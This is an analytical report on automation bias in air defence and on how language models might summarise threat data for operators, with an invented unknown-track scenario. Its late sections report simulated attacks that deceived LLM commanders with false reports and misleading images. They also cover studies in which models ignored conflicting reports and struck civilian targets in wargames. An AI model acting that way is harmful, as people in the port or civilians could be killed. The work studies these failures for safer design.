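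Some of the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake. Participants also got only 2.65 of their five practice rounds right on average, hardly better than chance, and it is sensible for someone who is guessing to follow an aid that has supposedly passed extensive tests. The curve therefore measures how much advice influenced people, and only part of that influence was automation bias.

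In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds in which it gave advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. Among rounds in which the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they believed the source was well tested, but how the source was described made almost no difference to the public.

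This is encouraging, but it does not show that military training was the reason. The cadets came from one country, had passed a selective admissions process, and took the test three years after the public did. They were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with the public's 52%. The statistical adjustment accounts only roughly for this difference.

### Rejecting good advice

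An operator can also reject a correct warning and let a missile through. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, cites a 2025 review that found people more often rely on AI too little than too much. In the paper's own experiment, people missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI and were misled in 1.7%.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report a far larger imbalance, with cadets rejecting correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. These figures are probably much too high. The researchers counted people as rejecting correct advice if they did not switch, and their 1,592 rounds for the public are close to the 1,560 expected if they had included every easier round with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 conditions). If so, many of the supposed rejections came from people who had been right from the start and had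 no reason to switch.

Experience does not reliably teach people when to trust a machine. In Parakh and Feigh's *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), 26 people played a naval game in which one AI advised them on defence and another on attack. They had 30 seconds for each decision but saw the final result only at the end. After a bad result they often blamed the wrong adviser and changed decisions that had little to do with the failure. Air defence crews get even poorer feedback, since they may never learn whether a track they left alone was a threat.

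### When a third of the alarms are false

An operator may also accept a wrong "hostile" label because such labels are less reliable than the software's test results suggest. Suppose that 2% of tracks are hostile, and that a classifier catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among 10,000 tracks, it correctly labels 198 of the 200 hostile ones, but it also labels 98 of the 9,800 harmless ones as hostile. Only 198 of its 296 hostile labels, or 67%, are correct.

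The table shows what an operator's check adds.

| Operator's check | Hostile tracks approved for firing | Harmless tracks approved for firing | Approvals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 198 | 98 | 67% |
| Catches half of the false labels | 198 | 49 | 80% |
| Catches half, but also rejects one correct label in 20 | 188 | 49 | 79% |
| Uses only the classifier's evidence and catches one false label in 20 | 198 | 93 | 68% |

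An operator who catches half of the false labels prevents 49 wrong shots, but a fifth of the shots they approve are still at harmless tracks. To make 95% of approvals correct, the operator would have to catch 89% of the false labels. An operator who also rejects one correct label in 20 lets about ten more threats through, five times as many as the classifier missed.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, explains these results. Before the classifier labels a track, the odds that it is hostile are 2 to 98. A hostile label is 99 times as likely for a hostile track as for a harmless one, so it multiplies the odds by 99, to about 2 to 1. If an operator then approves every correct hostile label and half of the false ones, the odds that an approved track is hostile double to about 4 to 1.

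If the operator sees only the speed, height and course that the classifier already used, requiring their approval may barely reduce the chance of error. A friendly jet whose descent matches the software's criteria for a missile will probably look like a missile on the operator's screen too, as the Tornado did in 2003. Reviewing the same data can help if the software weighed them badly, or if a plain "hostile" label hides a borderline case. A larger improvement usually requires evidence the classifier lacked, such as a flight plan or a radio call.

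People are poor at judging how likely a positive result is to be correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example in which 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Only about 7% of women who test positive have cancer, yet even doctors often give a much higher figure. In the paper's experiment, 46 members of the public diagnosed colds, influenza and dengue fever with an AI's help. They were worse at judging when to rely on the AI if its training data had contained too many dengue cases.

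Drills can mislead a crew, as the end of a raid can. If half of the tracks in a drill are hostile, the classifier's hostile labels are correct 99% of the time, and the crew rightly learns to trust them. On an ordinary patrol where 2% of tracks are hostile, one in three of the same classifier's hostile labels would be wrong.

### Did the Army and the Navy teach opposite biases?

CSET argues that armed services can build a bias into their crews, and compares the US Army's Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis to make the case. The two systems have much the same automatic functions, but the services used them differently:

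| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Preferred decisions by people |
| Training | Rote drills | A 1991 manual warned that the friend-or-foe equipment might be faulty |
| Staffing | Fairly junior console operators, according to Hawley | Several qualified sailors worked on identifying a track |
| Accident | Crews trusted wrong labels in 2003 | The Vincennes crew missed correct data in 1988 |

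This comparison is useful because the automation was similar, so it cannot easily explain the difference by itself. But much else differed besides training and doctrine. A Patriot crew in 2003 was watching for ballistic missiles from a battery on land, while the Vincennes was manoeuvring hard in a gun battle. CSET leaves time pressure, workload and stress out of its analysis, although it calls the stress aboard the Vincennes extreme. Two services and a handful of accidents are too few to show how much each difference mattered.

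The Vincennes is also a doubtful example of bias against a machine. CSET writes that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but the inquiry's papers show that it did not identify the aircraft's type. There is also little sign that the crew distrusted the computer. The Navy's manual was not sceptical throughout, either. It told crews that if they were short of time and had received no correct friend-or-foe reply, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy". In 2024 the crew of another Aegis ship, the Gettysburg, took the lack of a reply from faulty equipment as a sign of a threat, which looks more like the error that CSET associates with Patriot.

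Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) instead attributes several military accidents, including the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, to too little contact between the people who developed the software and the people who used it. In an earlier Patriot failure, for example, the system tracked missiles less precisely the longer its computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running for so long. Training crews to be more sceptical of the system would not have fixed this problem.

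CSET's comparison shows that two services can use similar automation in very different ways, and drills plausibly taught Patriot crews to trust theirs. Measuring the effect of training would require randomly assigning similar crews to different training on the same system, then deliberately showing them wrong labels.

### Can students stand in for crews?

Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. The later results from West Point count against this, since the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. But the cadets were students who had not worked at an air defence console, and they were identifying drawings of aircraft with no lives at stake.

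Trained crews might do better or worse than the people in these experiments. They know their equipment and can ask one another for help, but they may also have orders to fire quickly and years of practice in following the system's recommendations. Expertise does not always protect people. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites research in which doctors changed correct diagnoses to match an AI's wrong suggestions. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble military procedures for identifying targets, and call for tests with soldiers and police.

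Another difference is that the advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time. An operator whose software gets one label in a thousand wrong has far better reason to trust it, and is probably much more likely to accept that wrong label.

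## What can a language model do with sensor and threat data?

Much of the evidence that could reveal a classifier's mistake is in airspace orders, chat windows and maintenance logs, which nobody has time to reread during an attack. A language model can read them in seconds, which is the best argument for putting one in an air defence command post. The best-documented trials cover related tasks, such as planning missions and answering questions about a manual, so they give only indirect evidence about a crew deciding whether to fire.

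### What conventional software does better

A radar measures distance well and direction less well, and a camera does the reverse. At 5 km, an error of 1 degree in direction misplaces an object by 87 m, while an error of 0.05 degrees misplaces it by about 4 m. Tracking software that uses both sensors therefore relies mainly on the radar for distance and on the camera for direction.

The software also weighs each new measurement against its own prediction. Suppose it predicts from an aircraft's earlier motion that the range is now 10.00 km, with a typical error of 100 m. The radar then measures 10.20 km, with a typical error of 50 m. The standard method weights each figure by one over the square of its error, so the measurement counts four times as much as the prediction:

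(1 × 10.00 + 4 × 10.20) / 5 = 10.16 km

If the two errors are independent, the combined estimate has a typical error of about 45 m, which is smaller than either. The software repeats this for every object at every radar update and produces a track table, with a row for each object giving its position, height, speed, course and any transponder reply.

A language model can read this table as text, along with intelligence reports, airspace orders, rules of engagement and radio or chat messages. It does not need the raw radar returns. Some models can also take still camera images as input.

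Timing is one reason to leave geometry and fire control to other software, even though today's strongest language models are very good at mathematics. A tracker has to finish its calculation before the next measurement arrives, and an interceptor needs steering corrections many times a second. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, so a longer answer takes longer. During a 1.5-second delay, a missile flying at 300 m/s covers 450 m.

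Conventional methods can also come with guarantees. There are 3,628,800 ways to pair ten interceptors with ten targets, one to one. The Hungarian algorithm, which dates from 1955, provably finds the pairing with the best total score. The number of steps it takes grows with the cube of the number of targets, so it needs roughly a thousand here. A language model might choose the same pairing, but the crew would need the algorithm to confirm that it was the best.

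The algorithm needs a numerical score for every pairing, though, and someone has to decide how much weight to give a hospital relative to an ammunition store. Commanders usually express such priorities in words, which a language model can work from.

### From a question to a summary

When an operator asks a question or a new unknown track appears, the system first searches for relevant documents. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) describe a typical method in their design for an assistant that Brazilian Air Force analysts could use offline. Their software cuts manuals into overlapping passages of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and turns each passage into a list of numbers, such that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. It does the same with the question and picks the 20 closest passages. A second, slower model then compares each of these with the question in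 detail. At most five go to the language model, so it would answer without the paragraph about relief flights if that paragraph ranked sixth.

The language model can call other software to get precise figures. For example, it can write a short structured request for how close a track will come to a port, and a conventional program returns the distance. The model can then make another call based on the result, such as one to check whether a radar is working.

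The model then writes a summary or a ranked list of options, ideally with a source for each statement. Before the operator reads it, ordinary software can check some of this output, such as whether the track exists, whether the height in the summary matches the table, and whether the rules allow every option listed.

A model's role also depends on which tool calls it is allowed to make. A model that can only read the track table provides decision support. If a model can also change a track's label from "unknown" to "hostile", it has taken over part of identification, even if it cannot fire.

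### One unknown track

In this invented example, a battery is defending a port. It is 14:31, cloud blocks the cameras, and the radar is following an object that nobody has identified. The system has these inputs:

| Source | Contents |
|---|---|
| Track table | Track 207 is 48 km to the north-east at a height of 2,400 m, flying at 95 m/s. Its course is 5 degrees off a direct line to the port, give or take 3 degrees. It has sent no military or civil transponder reply. |
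| Rules of engagement | Weapons tight. Crews may call a track hostile if it sends no valid reply and is outside every approved corridor. |
| Airspace order, 11:20 | A corridor for relief flights is open from 14:00 to 15:00, at heights of 2,000 to 3,000 m. |
| Flight plan | Relief flight RL31, a propeller aircraft, will fly through the corridor at 93 m/s. |
| Chat with RL31's airfield, 14:22 | RL31 is still on the ground. New departure time to follow. |
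| Intelligence report, 08:10 | Attack drones may come from the north-east today. The older type flies at 50 m/s. The newer type's speed is unknown. |
| Equipment log | The battery's IFF last received a valid reply, from any aircraft, at 14:05. |

The model calls a geometry program to calculate how close the track will come. The program returns a closest distance of 48 × sin 5°, or 4.2 km, which the track will reach in 503 seconds. Allowing for the error in the course, the distance could be anywhere from 1.7 km (48 × sin 2°) to 6.7 km (48 × sin 8°). A second call confirms that the track is inside the corridor. A third shows that RL31's airfield is 40 km from the track's present position, about seven minutes' flight at RL31's planned speed.

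A useful summary might read:

> Track 207 is unidentified. It will pass about 4 km from the port in 8 minutes (between 1.7 and 6.7 km, because its course is uncertain). It could be relief flight RL31, because it is in the relief corridor, at a permitted height and close to RL31's planned speed. But RL31 was on the ground at 14:22 and would have to have left by 14:24 to be here now. The track could also be an attack drone, because it sends no transponder reply and there was an intelligence warning at 08:10 of drones from the north-east. It is almost twice as fast as the older type of drone, and the newer type's speed is unknown. It does not meet the hostile criteria while it stays in the corridor. We do not know whether RL31 has taken off or whether our IFF is working. The last valid IFF reply from any aircraft came at 14:05. The fastest check is to ask the airfield whether RL31 has left.

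The line about 14:24 is probably the most useful. No single source contains it, and a busy operator is unlikely to work it out. It makes the reassuring explanation less likely without ruling it out, and it leads to a telephone call that could settle the question with minutes to spare.

The summary gives no probability that the track is friendly. A figure such as 80% would look precise but mean little unless somebody had checked how often tracks with that score turned out to be friendly in similar airspace. The time of each source matters more, because an intelligence report from 08:10 and a chat message from 14:22 deserve different weight, and the operator can judge this only if the summary gives both times.

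Reading the summary also takes time. At an ordinary 240 words a minute, its 150 or so words take nearly 40 seconds. An operator with eight minutes has time for that. An operator with 62 seconds, as in the earlier example of the sea-skimming missile, would use up most of the time available for judgement, and one with seven seconds could read only the first paragraph. A sensible design would show the first and last lines straight away and leave the rest for operators with time to read it.

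The line about the IFF might have helped the crew of the Gettysburg, who did not know that theirs had failed. But a model could have warned them only if somebody had recorded the fault in a log it could read. A model could have done less for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because they had no link to the wider air picture. On the Vincennes, a crew member reported the false altitude aloud. A system that transcribed speech and compared it with the track table might have caught the mistake, though the captain would still have had to notice the warning during a gun battle.

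### The OpenAI and Anduril partnership

In December 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anduril, an American weapons company, announced that they would work together to defend US and allied forces against drones. Albon reported that they planned to explore how AI models could "reduce the burden on human operators and improve situational awareness". They would train the models on Anduril's data about drone threats. Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* adds that OpenAI's tools would join Lattice, Anduril's software for gathering battlefield data, and help operators assess drones faster and more accurately.

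This sounds like decision support, but Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* also quotes the companies' broader aim to "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real time". Assessing a drone from a track table and several reports is a reasonable job for a language model. Responding in real time could mean anything from suggesting a weapon to firing it, and the announcement did not specify which.

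Two years later, there is no public sign that the partnership has fielded a product or produced a test result, though either could exist in secret.

OpenAI's later military work came through separate agreements. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a two-year prototype contract from 2025 worth up to $200 million. Google, xAI and Anthropic agreed the same year to develop military prototypes for uses including logistics and intelligence. In 2026 OpenAI also agreed to deploy its models on classified systems (OpenAI, *Our agreement with the Department of War*). The armed forces can therefore obtain language models, but these deals don't show that any air defence crew uses one to judge a track. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon was still looking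 for AI that could make missile defence less confusing.

### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has published more detail about its own experiments, the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). They concern battle management, which means deciding what each aircraft, weapon and supporting unit should do across a whole battle. These decisions usually take minutes, so the results do not apply directly to a crew with seconds to decide.

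CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* describes the first sprint, a two-week event in Las Vegas in April 2025 at which operators and programmers built prototype software together. The second, that summer, covered choosing a weapon for each target, a task closer to air defence. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that two companies' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour and ranked them by how well they fitted the situation and the commander's intent. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the sprints, said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster than people and offered 30 times as many solutions. Each recommendation took less than ten seconds, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and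 human judgement*.

That is about 300 solutions for each problem. An operator who spent five seconds on each would need 25 minutes to look through them, so in practice people will consider the first few and ignore the rest. The ranking therefore matters far more than the number of options. An airman who took part said the software usually gave reasons for its ranking. Those reasons help the operator judge the top options but do not reveal a better one ranked 40th.

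The third sprint, in September 2025, tested plans for larger operations, such as getting a bomber to its target with refuelling and other support. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, describes seven teams of developers, six of them from industry, working with American, Canadian and British operators. It gives these results:

| | People | AI tools |
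|---|---|---|
| Time to produce plans | About 19 minutes | Under a minute |
| Plans that were viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

These figures compare typical human performance with the best of several tools, although Collins gives the 97% as the result for AI systems in general. Henley does not explain who judged the plans, or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. Surprisingly, trained operators got fewer than half of their plans right, which may mean that the problems were unusually hard or the standard unusually strict.

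It would be more useful to compare people working alone with people using the tools. One operator described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good foundation to build on. The time she spent on the other 20% should also be counted, but the headline figures leave it out.

Ohlund also said that his team had observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, though he warned that language models might not know military jargon. Henley does not say how many outputs the team checked. If it checked 100, finding no hallucinations would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. She also does not explain which tools used language models and which used older planning methods, so we can't attribute the gains to language models in particular.

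DefenseScoop reports that a later, larger wargame in Las Vegas in May 2026 showed AI tools could significantly improve the Air Force's command and control. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes joint Air Force and Space Force battle management with government-owned tools, which would make the Air Force less dependent on any one supplier. All of these trials tested software under development, so they are not evidence that crews use it in operations.

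### Assigning interceptors in a simulation

In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), Autenrieb and Ostermann of the German Aerospace Center used a language model to assign simulated interceptors to targets, a task the Hungarian algorithm can already do. Ten interceptors defended three sites against ten targets that did not manoeuvre. The model updated the assignments during the engagement, taking one to two seconds for each reply. Conventional software steered the interceptors and checked the model's answers, with a standard algorithm as a backup. The interceptors hit every target before it reached a protected zone.

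Standard algorithms did about as well. Autenrieb and Ostermann argue that the language model has an advantage because engineers don't need to set numerical weights for distance, urgency and the value of each site. But they gave the model written instructions to prefer nearby targets and protect the most important sites, so people still set the priorities. The model then determined how much each priority counted, which is harder for an engineer to inspect than a numerical weight.

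The model's consistency is also hard to attribute to its reasoning, because the procedure could start from the Hungarian algorithm's answer and the instructions told the model to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better. A program that repeated the first answer might have looked just as consistent. Autenrieb and Ostermann present the work as a proof of concept and leave thorough comparison with other methods for later. One simulation with simple targets shows that the connection works, but it gives little reason to replace the algorithm.

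### An assistant without an internet connection

Dantas and colleagues designed the Brazilian assistant for a more modest purpose, helping image analysts find the right part of a manual when identifying radars, antennas and command posts in reconnaissance pictures. The analyst makes the identification. The software can handle both text and pictures, and it runs on an ordinary laptop, so secret images don't have to leave the building.

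The evaluation so far has not tested that purpose. Four analysts took a ten-question multiple-choice test on radio waves and antennas, and could consult the manual. Three got every answer right and one got eight. The four took 15 to 42 minutes, with an average of 26.5. Dantas and colleagues then gave the same test to three language models twice, first asking only for the letter of each answer and then also for written reasons.

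| Model | Letter only | With written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters | 8 of 10 in 7.1 minutes | 8 of 10 in 20.3 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14 billion parameters | 8 of 10 in 23.7 minutes | 8 of 10 in 38.0 minutes |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 7 of 10 in 0.5 minutes | 5 of 10 in 7.4 minutes |

The system matched only the lowest of the four human scores, though the paper's summary describes this as matching the human score in 7.1 minutes. It was that fast only when it left out the reasons an analyst would need to check its answers. With reasons, Qwen took 20.3 minutes, longer than the 15 minutes taken by the analyst with the same score. Ten questions are also too few to measure accuracy well, since a system that was right 50% of the time, or 95%, could score eight.

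Qwen took about two minutes per question when it gave reasons, and by then the sea-skimming missile in the earlier example would have hit the ship. Better hardware would cut this delay sharply, since most of it came from running the model on a laptop graphics card that was too small for it. The models tested were also small and far behind the best ones available in late 2026. The test is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to work offline on cheap equipment than of the limits of language models.

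Dantas and colleagues also asked the analysts to write a target report by hand. The analysts rated the mental demand at 6 out of 7, but nobody has yet measured whether the assistant reduces it. The researchers plan to have the same analysts write a report with the assistant's help, then rate their workload and their trust in the system. The multiple-choice test did not cover how the assistant handles pictures.

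### Agent Network

The Pentagon's most ambitious plan in this area is Agent Network, which it announced on 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk. An AI agent is a system that can pursue a goal over several steps, choosing which information to look up and which software to use. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) says in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that such agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The regional commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners in the project.

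The announcement describes support for commanders rather than for the crew of a single battery. The steps are the same as in the port example (retrieval, calls to other systems, then a list of options), but on a much larger scale.

Agent Network builds on the Maven Smart System, which American forces already use. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that Maven's computer-vision models find possible targets in satellite or drone video and mark them with a box. The user can then select one, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack. Detecting targets this way does not require a language model. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told Congress in May that Maven and a companion data system had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks during the war with Iran (Stanley, 2026). That figure shows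 heavy use but does not measure accuracy, and it comes from strikes rather than air defence.

The Department of War says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. But if the agents scan thousands of reports and present three options, their selection determines what the commander sees. The commander can reject all three but has no easy way to notice a fourth that the agents left out. The same problem could arise on a smaller scale in the port example, where a summary that omitted the airfield's message would have made track 207 look much more like RL31.

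The department has promised rigorous testing, but its announcement contains no results. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, doubt that established tests could justify broad claims about such a system. They reviewed 240 testing practices and identified eight underlying assumptions, all of which agents weaken. These include that a system behaves the same way when a test is repeated and that testers can specify its inputs. An agent may choose different sources from one run to the next, and one that remembers earlier work can change without anybody updating it.

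Richard and colleagues think that testers could still support narrower claims, such as claims about an agent with a bounded mission, enforced limits on its actions and measured variation between runs. For the battery at the port, testers could fix the seven sources, run the same case a hundred times and count how often the summary includes the 14:22 message. If the agent may also search other databases, or carry over what it concluded about yesterday's tracks, that count no longer describes the system the crew is using.

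## What can go wrong when a language model summarises threats for an operator?

Suppose that track 207, the unidentified object approaching the port at 14:31, is relief flight RL31. The aircraft took off at 14:23, a minute after the airfield's last message, and seems silent only because the battery's IFF has failed. Its flight plan takes it down to an airstrip 4 km from the port. A good summary prompts the operator to telephone the airfield and learn that RL31 has left, while a bad one could lead her to shoot down a relief flight or, in another case, to ignore a drone.

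Researchers have published little about how language model summaries fail in air defence. Most of the evidence comes from medical records, pictures of flight paths and simulated wars, so it is a better guide to how summaries fail than to how often an air defence crew would encounter each failure.

### Invented facts

A language model builds an answer from words that are likely to come next, given its training and the text it has received. This process doesn't require a source for each statement. The good summary of track 207 contained the deduction that RL31 would have to have left by 14:24. A bad summary could turn this into "RL31 left at 14:24", which sounds like a report from the airfield but has no source. Here the invented statement is nearly right, but if the track were a drone, it could get people in the port killed.

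Estimates of how often language models invent information in summaries vary widely. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites two evaluations of AI-written medical summaries. In one, by Kahl and colleagues, clinicians flagged five invented statements in 147 summaries. In the other, Williams and colleagues found invented information in 42% of GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits. GPT-4 is an old model, but the gap doesn't measure progress because the two evaluations also used different records.

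An invented fact at least appears on the screen, so ordinary software could check the summary against its sources and mark the fact as unsupported.

### Omitted facts

An omission is harder to catch than an invention. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that missing information leaves no text to inspect, and every sentence in the summary may be true. Someone looking for omissions has to go back to the sources and decide what mattered. The clinicians in Kahl's study flagged 46 omissions, nine times as many as inventions.

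Lin and colleagues trained software on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which facts doctors include in their summaries, then used it to find facts missing from summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two clinicians reviewed the ten most likely omissions in each of 25 summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten as important. That figure is hard to judge without the same count for summaries written by doctors, since any short summary leaves things out. Air defence also has no obvious equivalent of the thousands of doctors' summaries used to train the software.

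Now suppose the search for documents about track 207 misses RL31's flight plan. The airfield's message about RL31 then seems to concern an unrelated aircraft, so the model leaves it out of the summary too. The rest of the summary is accurate. At 14:33 the track, now 37 km away, descends below 2,000 m, the floor of the relief corridor. It has sent no valid reply and is outside every corridor, so it meets the hostile criteria, and the crew may fire.

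An operator who had seen the flight plan would have expected the descent, and would probably have phoned the airfield already. Without the plan, she sees an unknown object leave the corridor and descend towards the port on a day with a drone warning. Firing would be a reasonable decision on that evidence.

Suppose, for illustration, that an operator who hasn't seen the plan would put the chance of a drone at 50%. A relief aircraft would match the plan's route, speed and descent 90% of the time, and a drone 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the match lowers the chance of a drone to about 5%. If RL31 carries five people and a drone would kill ten in the port, the expected-loss rule favours firing when the chance of a drone is above 5/15, or 33%. Leaving out the plan therefore changes the operator's decision from "hold" to "fire", although the operator reasons correctly in both cases.

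Other omissions would mislead her differently:

| Missing from the summary | How track 207 looks | What a reasonable operator might do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Perhaps RL31, perhaps a drone | Telephone the airfield |
| Flight plan | An unknown object leaving the corridor | Fire |
| Airfield's 14:22 message | Very probably RL31 | Turn to another track |
| Time of the last valid IFF reply | An aircraft not answering a working IFF | Treat the silence as strong evidence of a threat |
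| Airspace order | Outside every corridor at 14:31 | Fire two minutes sooner |

Leaving out the airfield's message does no harm here because the track is RL31, but it would be the deadliest omission in the table if the track were a drone.

### False confidence

A language model can state a guess as firmly as a fact. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dietzsch and Shiguemori (2026) tested Gemini and ChatGPT on pictures of flight paths, some of them suspicious. The two models reached 96% accuracy, against 75% for a conventional neural network. But the more accurate of the two was systematically overconfident and produced "conceptual hallucinations", while the other expressed "useful doubt" about ambiguous cases. Dietzsch and Shiguemori prefer the model that expressed doubt where a person makes the decision.

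When a model expresses doubt about some tracks, the operator can check those first. Suppose a model misjudges 40 tracks in 1,000. If it expresses doubt about 100 tracks, including 30 of those 40, an operator can find three quarters of the errors by checking a tenth of the tracks. If it sounds equally sure about every track, she has to check 750 to expect to find 30 errors.

Conflicting sources make the problem worse. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts and scored their decisions from 0 to 1. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 with full information, 0.74 with 40% of it missing and 0.48 with 40% of it contradicted. The exact scores matter less than how the models failed, because AI models marked the answers and a human commander would also do worse with so many false reports. The tested models tended to pick one report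 and ignore the conflict, and they did not reliably become more cautious or ask for clarification when information was missing.

For track 207, RL31's flight plan conflicts with the airfield's last message. If a model resolved this conflict by itself and wrote either "this is RL31" or "this is not RL31", the operator would have no reason to telephone.

### Different answers to the same input

A language model usually picks each word at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely ones. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models each question five times at a temperature of 1. On questions about escalating a crisis, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time.

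This sounds worse than it is. If all the questions were alike, a model that gave its most common answer 84% of the time would give it all five times in about 42% of cases (0.84⁵ ≈ 0.42) and at least four times in about 82%. The observed figure for at least four was 67%, so the models answered some questions consistently and varied a good deal on others. Jensen and colleagues also shuffled the answer options each time, so some of the variation may come from their order.

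At the port, two neighbouring batteries might receive different summaries, one opening with the relief flight and the other with the drone warning. A lower sampling temperature would make the summaries more alike, but the model would also repeat its mistakes more consistently. An operator who asks twice can learn from differing answers that the case is doubtful, but matching answers are not a second opinion.

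### Delay

In *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026) had language models direct simulated defenders against intruders. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap model, typically took 2.0 seconds to reply, and the more capable GPT-6.1 Sol took 5.7 seconds. The slower reply hardly matters for track 207, with eight minutes left, but a crew with seven seconds for judgement would have only 1.3 seconds to read the answer. Ullah and colleagues paused the simulation during each reply, so their other results do not include the effect of this delay.

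A battery that has lost its network connection may have to run a smaller model on its own computer. Li and colleagues ran three such models on a gaming laptop, where a decision took 27 to 31 seconds on average. Storing the models' internal numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 cut the average to 17 to 20 seconds but made the decisions worse. For example, the share of points with a legal constraint at which Llama 3.2 complied with the law fell from 31% to 7.5%.

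Checking a summary adds to the delay. The omission detector for medical records, for example, needed about 18 seconds. Meanwhile the summary goes out of date. If the airfield reports RL31's departure while the model is writing, the operator may still read that nobody knows whether it has left.

### False information from an adversary

An attacker who knows that crews do not fire on relief flights has a reason to make a drone resemble one. A language model adds to the danger because it draws on many sources that an enemy might try to falsify, and it can combine a false report with true ones in a fluent paragraph.

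Ullah and colleagues tested the effect of false reports by having one defender report false positions. With a cheap model in command, intruders broke through in 22 of 60 runs, compared with 15 of 60 when all defenders reported honestly. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a stronger model, in command, they broke through in 4 runs with false reports and 8 without, so there was no sign that the false reports harmed its defence.

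GPT-6.1 Sol did much worse when appearances were misleading. The researchers added birds and civilian drones to the airspace and gave the models a picture of every object. The two teams using GPT-6.1 Sol lost no defenders to harmless objects, whereas each team using the cheap model lost between three and five of its 20. But when the pictures made intruders look harmless, GPT-6.1 Sol decided not to pursue them about 60% of the time, up from 1% in one team and 16% in the other. The speed data often ruled out the harmless explanation. Adding a one-sentence warning to the instructions cut these rates to 0% and 25%, but the cheap model still often left the intruders alone.

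The simulation was simple, and the appearance tests covered only five starting positions. Even so, a model that is excellent with genuine data can fail badly when someone tries to deceive it. The warning helped because whoever wrote it already knew what the deception would be.

### Legal risk in simulated wars

A summary may also recommend an action, so it matters whether language models respect the law of war. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) put three models in charge of simulated countries during an air conflict. Each of the 90 simulations had six countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. Each turn, a country could choose up to three of 30 actions, which included five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals, and five on dual-use targets such as railway stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians.

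| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any strike on a civilian target | About two thirds | About one third | About one sixth |
| Civilian targets struck per simulation (95% confidence interval) | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) |
| Dual-use targets struck per simulation | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |

Every model sometimes chose unlawful targets. The only statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes was between Llama and Gemini. Estimated civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose during the simulations, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

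Six countries taking three actions per turn for 14 turns take 252 actions. If they chose at random, they would strike 42 civilian targets on average, so the models did avoid these targets, though not reliably. Drinkall acknowledges that the study has no human baseline, and that it may have encouraged aggression because half of the available options were strikes.

These results have limited bearing on air defence. A battery crew has to work out what an approaching object is, whereas the simulated governments chose what to attack on the ground and had no uncertain information to interpret. We can't use the study to estimate how often a model would mistake RL31 for a drone. It is more relevant to a headquarters that wants options for striking back, and it is good evidence that the choice of model affects the legal risk.

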